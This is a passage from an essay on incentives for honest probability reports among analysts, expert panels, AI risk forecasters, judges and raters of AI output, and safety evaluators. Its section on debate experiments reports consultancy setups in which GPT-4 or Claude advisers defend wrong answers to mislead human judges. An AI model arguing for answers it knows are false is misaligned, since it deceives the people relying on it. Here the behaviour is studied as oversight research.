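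Private records occasionally show whether an adviser believed his public advice. In 2002 New York's attorney general released emails by Henry Blodget, a well-known internet analyst at the brokerage Merrill Lynch. In one, Blodget called InfoSpace, a company that Merrill had been recommending to investors, "a piece of junk". He settled civil fraud charges the next year without admitting or denying them. Hong and Kubik recount that Merrill had hired Blodget after the departure of Jonathan Cohen, an analyst who was unwilling to go along with companies' own projections.

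Inexperienced analysts also have a reason to stay close to the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even after accounting for accuracy. Together, this result and Lamont's findings fit Ottaviani and Sørensen's suggestion that forecasters should be cautious early in their careers and bold later.

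A forecaster who stays close to the consensus can still be honest. *Higher-order beliefs among professional stock market forecasters* found that forecasters were influenced by what they expected others to predict, but not for reputational reasons. Share prices depend partly on what other investors expect, so an honest forecaster may take those expectations into account.

### Intelligence analysts who hold back

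Intelligence analysts tend to be underconfident. For example, they might give a probability of 80% to events that happen 90% of the time. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes assessed 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that underconfidence was the main fault. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated overall.

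Fear of blame could explain the analysts' underconfidence, since a government may forgive an analyst who said 80% and was wrong more readily than one who said 99%. The underconfidence was stronger on questions that mattered more to policymakers, where a mistake would presumably attract more criticism.

The analysts may also have felt genuinely unsure. Their underconfidence was stronger on harder questions, and important questions may make people doubt themselves even when nobody will punish them. The analysts seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, so they weren't just playing it safe by staying near the middle of the scale.

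A reader can correct underconfidence without knowing its cause. Mandel and Barnes moved the analysts' probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, which removed much of the underconfidence. They could do this because they had hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes. Someone who reads a single report about a dangerous AI model has no such record and would have to guess the size and direction of the correction.

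### The *Challenger* estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones.

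Managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman pointed out that at that risk, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew the shuttles 135 times before retiring them in 2011, and lost two. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing even one shuttle in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 740.

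The engineers and managers worked for the same organisation, so a financial interest in the shuttle cannot by itself explain the difference. But managers had to defend the programme's budget, and engineers were closer to the evidence. Feynman thought NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure government funding, or might have sincerely believed their figures because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

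It is also possible that the low figure wasn't anyone's estimate. Feynman quoted an argument by NASA officials that the probability of success had to be very close to 1 because the shuttle carried people, and asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. People can easily report a safety target as a probability if nobody asks them what they would bet.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before *Challenger* was lost could not have settled the disagreement. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe, so their success was hardly evidence for the managers' number.

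The engineers also had evidence from earlier flights, on some of which hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. After one seal had eroded a third of the way through, officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Near misses are more common than disasters, and forecasts of them can be scored much sooner. An AI developer could ask its staff and evaluators for the probability that a model will get around a particular safeguard in the next month, and compare their answers with what happens.

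In a later memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and a manager to write down how likely a flight was to fail because of the main engines. The engineers answered about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that the risk could not be quantified, then gave 1 in 100,000 when pressed. Because everyone wrote an answer before hearing the others', the engineers couldn't defer to their boss.

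### Feedback, scoring and private answers

Quick feedback makes it possible to score people, but it doesn't guarantee honest numbers, because somebody still has to keep the scores and care about them. The Weather Channel could find out whether it had rained as soon as the Weather Service could. Doctors who refer patients to hospice can usually learn within weeks how long those patients lived.

An employer's other goals can also weaken the incentive that scores create. Anyone with the data could measure a stock analyst's accuracy, and brokerages did favour accurate analysts, but they also favoured optimistic ones. The Weather Service had no comparable reason to prefer one answer. Because it differed from the other employers in several ways, we can't tell from its record how much of its forecasters' calibration came from feedback, from scoring or from being blamed more evenly for errors in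 either direction.

Private answers seem to help when people give them before preparing a public number, or separately from it. The doctors told researchers estimates they would have kept from patients, whereas the anonymous economists mostly reused forecasts they had already made. An independent body could therefore ask each safety evaluator, before she drafts her report, for the probability she believes and the one she expects to publish. If the body kept individual answers from the developer, an evaluator could admit that the two differ without risking her next contract.

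## Expert panels on technical and AI risk

Engineers and health officials often need probabilities for events that are too rare to leave a useful record, such as a dam failure or an eruption that buries a town. They use expert elicitation, whose designers have long worried about experts' motives as well as their mistakes. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015), Gilberto Montibeller and Detlof von Winterfeldt call a judgement motivationally biased when the expert's wishes about an outcome or a decision affect the judgement. This covers both an engineer who knowingly understates the cost of a project she wants to build and one who has come to believe her own low figure.

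Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest choosing experts with opposing points of view, rewarding accuracy, and splitting a question into parts. An expert who would distort the chance of a disaster may answer more honestly about how often one valve fails. Splitting the question helps less if the expert can see how the parts fit together. If an organiser multiplies five probabilities to get the final risk, an expert who lowers each by 13% halves the result, and none of the five changes would look suspicious.

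### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the classical model, the best-known method for weighting experts, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. One of his requirements was that it encourage experts to state their true opinions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the model as a key aid to decisions during the long eruption that began in 1995 on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

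The organiser starts by asking the experts ten or more test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest number, 45% between her lowest and middle numbers, 45% between her middle and highest numbers, and 5% above her highest.

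The organiser compares these expected shares (p) with the actual ones (s) by adding up, over the four intervals,

s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by chance. If, out of ten true values, one falls below an expert's range, four fall in each of its two parts and one falls above it, her score is 0.83. If three fall below, two in each part and three above, her ranges are far too narrow and her score is about 0.002.

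An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016) describes it alongside the calibration score. The information score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the intervals, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the fraction of plausible values it covers. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles scores 1.15, while one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

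An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so they usually affect the weights more than information scores do. If the overconfident expert typically gives the narrow ranges and the well-calibrated expert gives the wide ones, the well-calibrated expert gets about fifteen times as much weight. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

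Giving more weight to experts who do well is a reputational reward, since it increases their influence over the panel's answer. The reward is fairly private, because reports on such panels usually list the experts without revealing who gave which answer.

Cooke showed that over a long enough run of test questions, an expert maximises her expected weight by giving percentiles that match her beliefs. But the score is calculated from all her answers together, and they can look well calibrated as a set even if none of them is honest. Suppose she faces twenty questions and knows only that every true value lies between 0 and 100. She sets her median at 100 on nine questions and at 0 on nine others, with ranges wide enough to include the true value. On the last two, she deliberately sets one range too high and the other too low. This gives her a perfect calibration score. An organiser who asked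 for her reasons would catch this at once, but milder adjustments would be harder to spot.

A more serious problem is that the weights reward honesty only on the test questions, where experts rarely have an outside stake. An evaluator who wants the panel to report a low risk does best by answering the test questions as carefully and honestly as she can, which earns her more influence, and then understating the risk on the question that matters. An organiser could make this harder by choosing test questions that give experts the same reason to misreport. For example, a panel on a new AI model could predict the results of safety tests that a second team has run but not yet published, since the developer would prefer low numbers there too.

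### Do the weights improve the answers?

Organisers have good reason to test their experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used the same studies to compare weighted panels with panels that gave everyone equal weight. The weighted panels did better in all but one study, but they had an unfair advantage because they were scored on the same questions that had determined the weights.

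In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran a harder test, in which he removed one test question at a time, set the experts' weights using the others, and scored the panel on the question he had removed. The advantage of weighting became much less clear. Cooke objected that removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, just before the panel is scored on it. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several such tests.

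Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the panels on the rest. Weighted panels scored higher than equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if weighting made no difference. They scored higher mainly because their answers were more precise. Their calibration was worse, at about three-quarters of the equal-weight score. An organiser most worried about missing a rare disaster might reasonably prefer equal weights.

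### Anonymity, discussion and declared interests

Other methods try to protect honest reports by structuring how experts talk to each other. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed, experts first answer alone. They then see everyone's numbers under code names, discuss the differences, and privately answer again. The organiser averages the second answers.

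The Sheffield method, associated with the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, also begins with private answers. But the experts then discuss them openly with a facilitator and agree on a single set of probabilities, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

The IDEA protocol better protects a junior employee who disagrees with her boss, because the rest of the group doesn't have to know which second answer is hers. The Sheffield method makes it easier to challenge someone who has deliberately shifted her estimate, because she has to defend it in person. However, under the Sheffield method the group's final answer may not match what any of the experts believes, so it isn't any one expert's honest report.

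Experts declare their interests on the Sheffield method's standard forms, while the IDEA protocol relies more on a varied group and on second answers given in private. Declarations help readers, but they don't show whether a probability is too high or too low, as with the evaluator who owned shares in a developer.

Anthropic could have used something like the IDEA protocol for its survey on whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher. All sixteen employees would have seen the anonymous answers, discussed what the threshold meant and answered again in private. The eleven who first gave the reassuring answer would have had the same chance to reconsider as the other five.

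### What the AI panels reward

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason to share information that they would have reason to withhold in an ordinary contest. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could check for decades, and it published the results by group without attributing forecasts to individuals.

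The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays panelists a fee for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy. It scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantities with other proper scoring rules. It also awards prizes for the best written reasons. People and language models judge these by secret criteria, so that panelists can't tailor their writing to the criteria. Murphy and colleagues quote panelists' reasons without naming them, which removes most of the reward for taking a position to impress readers.

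They also acknowledge that large prizes for the top forecasters could encourage extreme reports. Several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but the panel may lose the people who know most about an unreleased model, and that weakness is harder to fix.

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about major risks. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert thought AI had a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's forecast for 2100 is 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

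Accuracy prizes can do little to make panelists report these probabilities honestly. A panelist who believes the risk by 2030 is 1% but reports 0.3% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.00005. Even at $1,000 per point, that would cost her five cents, and she wouldn't lose it until 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* shows that many questions in the tenth survey, held in June and July on AI's benefits, also run to 2050 or beyond.

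For a separate study of biological risk, the institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median specialist puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rises to 1.5% if language models reach several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Nobody can ever score this comparison against an outcome, and the same is true of the estimates for cyberattacks with and without AI's help.

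The research group AI Impacts ran the largest surveys of AI researchers and paid respondents nothing for accuracy. Its late 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Other respondents were asked about the chance of this happening because people were unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently shaped the answers. Many of these researchers probably had no settled number to report.

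*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts. In this method, participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and then revise. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity protects experts who disagree with their colleagues, but it doesn't reward them for accuracy.

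SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has led work that turns expert estimates into quantitative models of AI risk, including the models of cyberattacks described at the start. Its experts estimate each step of an attack separately, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt would advise. They can still see that a lower number at any step makes AI look safer, and few steps produce outcomes that could be used to score their estimates. The organisers depend mostly on discussion, written reasons and the experts' wish to be accurate.

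### Why specialists and generalists disagree about catastrophe

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the organiser Ezra Karger explains that experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while superforecasters gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and about 0.4% among superforecasters. At least one group must be badly wrong, but neither was necessarily dishonest.

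Selection probably explains part of the gap. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to study the subject and to spend months in a tournament about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophe. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed.

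The institute recruited more widely for its later panel, whose experts and superforecasters mostly agree. The tournament's AI specialists had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, using the same threshold of 10% of people dying. The later panel's experts gave a lower chance, even if progress is rapid. Wider recruitment may not fully explain the lower estimate, because the surveys were four years apart and asked the question differently.

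Murphy and colleagues could check one kind of selection bias directly. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those they invited and 28% of those who responded. Giving these respondents less weight did not meaningfully change the panel's overall results, though at that stage the results were mostly about AI's progress and effects rather than catastrophe. Staff of leading AI companies were underrepresented, making up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents, and weighting cannot recover the views of employees who differ from the colleagues who took part.

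Loyalty might also cause the gap. A specialist whose grants depend on AI seeming dangerous has a reason to report a high number, and a company employee may have a reason to report a low one. A superforecaster known for sober judgement may not want to risk that reputation by predicting the end of the world.

There is little evidence for this. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, although these groups have different employers and sources of funding. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25%, far above the panel's median, so working for an AI company doesn't reliably produce reassuring numbers. Superforecasters also don't play down every danger from AI. In the ninth survey, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people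 or did $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%.

The institute could test loyalty more directly by telling a randomly chosen half of the panelists, before a survey, that it would publish their names beside their forecasts. If named company staff gave lower numbers than their anonymous colleagues, or named safety researchers gave higher ones, reputation would be the likely reason.

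The two groups may disagree because they have seen different evidence, in which case sharing it should bring their estimates closer together. In the tournament, they exchanged arguments for four months and were offered a reward for persuading each other, but neither side moved the other much. Evidence from an experiment had more effect. In 2025 the group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range. People who were reporting numbers out of loyalty would have had less reason to change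 them.

Sincere disagreement about how the world works seems to explain much of what remains. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate on AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

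Yet when the organisers asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30%, compared with 40% for the other group. Sceptics who were reporting low numbers to protect their reputations would have had little reason to give a figure as high as 30%. It seems more likely that they really expected change to come slowly and give people time to respond.

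### Honest forecasts of AI progress that were too low

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to AI advances that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
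| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The newer panel also underestimated AI progress. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI researchers who weren't paid for accuracy did no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems less than two years later.

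These misses are poor evidence of dishonesty, because people with very different incentives erred in the same direction. Superforecasters had no AI company to please and were competing on accuracy. Todd, who sits on the newer panel, had publicly argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, which gave him a reputational reason to forecast rapid progress. But he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. He attributes his early errors partly to doubting that a recent acceleration would last and partly to misjudging how quickly test scores rise once they start to improve.

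The four misses in the table are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters expected too much change in some other areas, overestimating how quickly green hydrogen would become cheap and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air.

The institute found that, across the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk by 2100. The people who had forecast AI progress best did not agree about the danger, so readers can't use that record to decide which long-range numbers to rely on. This is also a problem for applying Cooke's model to AI catastrophe, because the model assumes that experts who do well on the test questions deserve more weight on the real question.

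Underestimating progress can still make an honest risk forecast too low. Most specialists in the biological risk study thought that language models wouldn't match the team of virologists until after 2030. Researchers who ran the test found that OpenAI's o3 had apparently done so by April 2025. Based on their own earlier answers, specialists who had honestly reported a risk of 0.3% then had a reason to report a higher one.

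## People who judge and rate AI output

If the questions have an answer key, researchers can score people's judgments of AI answers within minutes. It would therefore be easy to pay these judges by a proper scoring rule, but the best-known experiments paid them by the hour.

### Judging debates for a place on a leaderboard

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can find the right answer when the experts advising them may be lying. A judge answered questions about science fiction stories that they couldn't read. In a debate, two people who could read the whole story argued for different answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. In a "consultancy", the judge questioned one person, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. In other sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

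After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or asked for another round. Her score was

log₂(probability she gave to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who reported 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The screen showed the score she would get for each answer if it were correct, and a leaderboard ranked judges by their average scores. Scores did not affect their pay, so the leaderboard offered only a reputational reward.

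| Format | Correct judgements | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | −1.16 |

In three of the four formats, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and leaving. A judge who was right 80% of the time and always reported 80% would have averaged −0.72 before any deduction for extra rounds. Those deductions explain less than half of the gap between −0.72 and the −1.16 in the last row. Overconfidence probably explains much of the rest, because a judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6. In every format, judges were too confident when they reported 90% or more. Even in debates between people, judgements made with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

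The leaderboard may have made this worse, since contests can reward exaggeration, but every judge was on it, so there is no comparison group. The scoring formula also gave judges a reason to stop early. In a third of the mistaken judgements in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before the other side could reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases or increasing the reward for being right.

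Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar questions with AI debaters and paid judges $35 an hour. During training they also showed judges a quadratic score meant to encourage calibrated reports. Many judges decided that the best way to raise it was to give the most confident answer every time. But a judge who is 70% sure and reports 95%, the highest number allowed, expects a worse Brier score (0.27) than if she reports 70% (0.21). The students in the urn experiment misunderstood a similar rule and reported numbers too close to 50%, so confusion about a scoring rule can push reports in either direction.

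The researchers removed the score, asked judges to aim for calibration, and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game. In the main experiment, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and they were somewhat underconfident in debates. When they read a finished debate and gave at least 75% confidence, they were right 94% of the time. These results suggest that training could be an alternative to payment by score. But the researchers had also dismissed nine of the original 30 judges for disagreeing too often with the others or explaining their answers badly, so training may not be the only cause of the results.

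### Newer experiments and a bonus that nobody won

Later experiments used questions on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70% and improved their Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consulting a single AI adviser, which defended the wrong answer about half the time, left accuracy at about 60% and worsened the Brier score from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge who reported 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The judges consulted the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked those who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates, so practice and selection may explain part of the difference.

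*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 human judges and ten scientific topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among judges who consulted one AI adviser, accuracy fell from 51% to 49% while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

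These confidence ratings are not quite probability reports, because the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". A judge who was guessing between two statements could honestly have written either 0 or 50. The ratings were still informative. When judges gave 85 or more after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements.

Carro and colleagues also put judges into groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a simple majority. The judges didn't know that their confidence would be used to weight their votes. If they had, any judge who wanted her side to win would have had a reason to overstate her confidence.

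Both experiments compared ways of informing judges, not rewarding them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing an incentive in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question a chatbot before stating a final probability. Everyone earned about £18 and could win another £6, but the researchers told only a randomly chosen half about the bonus. Knowing about it did not significantly change people's accuracy, calibration or reported probabilities.

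However, the bonus did not depend on the probability report. To win it, a participant had to question the chatbot well enough that an AI model imitating the conversation would improve by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions, and nobody did. Participants had little reason to think a more honest report would help them win, so we can't conclude from this result that payment by score would fail.

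In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each. The researchers were unhappy with the incentives in the first wave, so they offered people in the second wave $15 for each correct answer. Their analysis counted an answer as correct if the person assigned it a probability above 50%. A bonus on that basis rewards choosing the right answer but pays the same for 51% as for 99%. The researchers also changed the instructions between waves and didn't assign people to waves at random, so comparing the waves can't isolate the effect of the money.

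None of these experiments randomly varied a payment for the probability report itself, so their results can't show whether paying judges by score makes them more honest, more accurate or better calibrated.

The first of Recchia's experiments also shows a limit of paying judges by score. The chatbot's initial answers were right 75% of the time, while people who had questioned it were right only 71% of the time. A judge who gave 75% to the chatbot's answer on every question would have been perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the average participant, without checking anything. She would have earned well under a proper scoring rule. To reward checking, the payer would need to include many questions that the AI gets wrong, without revealing which ones.

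### Payment per item and hidden questions

Raters, who label or compare AI outputs, usually work faster and for less money than these judges. Suppose a company pays raters ten cents for each pair of chatbot replies they compare. A rater who spends two minutes on each pair earns $3 an hour, while one who glances at each for twenty seconds earns $18. Payment per item rewards speed, so the company has to reward care some other way.

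Companies often mix in hidden questions whose answers they already know, and pay the rater a bonus or let her keep the job if she gets enough of them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that can check only a sample of each rater's work. Its theory implies that the hidden questions should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones.

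A bonus for answering hidden questions correctly encourages care less when the official answers are debatable. Suppose the company hides 20 questions with two options each and pays a bonus for at least 16 right answers. Someone who guesses will win it about 0.6% of the time, while a careful rater who gets 95% of the questions right will almost always win it. But if the questions are so debatable that careful raters match the official answer only 70% of the time, a careful rater will lose the bonus about three times in four and may reasonably decide that care isn't worth the effort.

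The format matters because a rater who can recognise the hidden questions will be careful only with those. In experiments on human preference data, Liu and colleagues found that their questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, in which survey respondents are told to choose a particular answer.

Like the test questions in Cooke's model for expert panels, hidden questions reward good answers only where the organiser already knows the truth.

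### A bonus for agreeing

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can instead pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose a rater has to say whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct. She has noticed a doubtful dosage and believes there is a 40% chance the advice is correct, so her honest answer is "incorrect". But the advice is fluent and confidently worded, and she thinks each other rater has an 80% chance of calling it correct.

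Suppose a rater thinks an AI's answer has a 40% chance of being correct, but sees an 80% chance that another rater will call it correct. If she earns five cents for matching that rater, she expects four cents for saying "correct" and one cent for saying "incorrect", so she says "correct" even though she thinks that is probably wrong. If she instead earned five cents for being right, she would expect two cents for "correct" and three for "incorrect", so she would answer honestly.

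Comparing her with more people makes the problem worse. If nine others answer independently, the majority will say "correct" about 98% of the time, so she would lose the bonus almost every time she disagreed. Asking for a probability doesn't help if the payment still depends on agreement. If she expects the others to report 80% on average, and her bonus shrinks as her report moves away from their average, she will write 80% instead of 40%. The company then sees raters who all seem fairly sure, with no sign that one of them spotted a problem with the dosage.

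Agreement can be a useful sign of skill when most people are right. Khan and colleagues didn't want to use the answer key, so they dismissed judges partly for low agreement. When they later checked the key, agreement and accuracy ranked the judges very similarly. But in Carro's experiment, majorities of three judges chose the right statement only 43% of the time before reading a debate. A bonus for matching the majority would have paid for the wrong answer more often than the right one. Peer prediction also wouldn't protect a rater who notices something nobody else does.

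### Raters who want a different model

Some raters may care more about how the trained model behaves than about the bonus. For example, a rater who thinks chatbots are too willing to discuss weapons can exaggerate the danger of every borderline request, hoping the company will train its model to refuse more of them.

Suppose five raters estimate the chance that a request is dangerous, and the company trains the model to refuse if their average is above 30%. Four of them report 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The fifth believes the chance is 40%, but wants the model to refuse. If she reports 40%, the average is 22% and the model answers. If she reports 100%, the average is 34% and the model refuses.

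*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever data the others supply. A weaker version of the condition allows her a small gain from misreporting, up to a fixed limit.

In this example, the company could use the median instead of the average. The median is 20% whether the fifth rater reports 40% or 100%, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But the company would also ignore her when she reports 100% sincerely, perhaps because she is the only one who recognises a chemical named in the request. The company couldn't use hidden questions to tell which kind of rater she is, since someone who wants to influence the model also has good reason to answer them well and keep her job.

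### When the rater asks a chatbot

Raters can also earn more by giving the work to an AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise the abstracts of research papers. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over, and the researchers caution that other tasks may differ. But language models have become far more capable since then, so raters could now hand over many more tasks.

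Every payment described above can encourage raters to consult a model. A rater who is paid per item finishes sooner by doing so. A good model also gets many of the hidden questions with highly certain answers right. If the company pays for agreement, two raters who consult the same model will match each other more often than two who think for themselves.

Using a model may even make the answers more accurate. On Carro's questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 58% for people. But a company can ask Claude for its opinion directly. It pays for human raters partly to catch mistakes that AI models share. Suppose a chatbot makes such a mistake, and 70% of people who check the answer themselves would notice it. If 40% of raters hand the check to a model that misses the mistake, only 42% of all raters will report it, and the company may conclude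 that most people found nothing wrong.

A rater who copies a model's 90% because she trusts the model may be reporting honestly, since 90% is then what she believes, but her report isn't independent. A scoring rule gives her the same score as a rater who reached 90% on her own, so a company that needs independence has to look at how raters work as well as what they report. In Recchia's second experiment, the freelancers could not use chatbots and had to record their screens while they did their research. A company could also include test questions, hidden among the regular ones, that careful people answer correctly and popular models get wrong, although it would have to keep replacing them as the models improve.

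## Safety evaluators and who pays them

A safety evaluator's fee, or her access to the next model, often depends on the company whose model she is judging. Auditors of factories and company accounts usually work under similar arrangements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator randomly assigned about half the eligible factories in two industrial regions to a different arrangement and measured how it affected the auditors' honesty.

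### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends a report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

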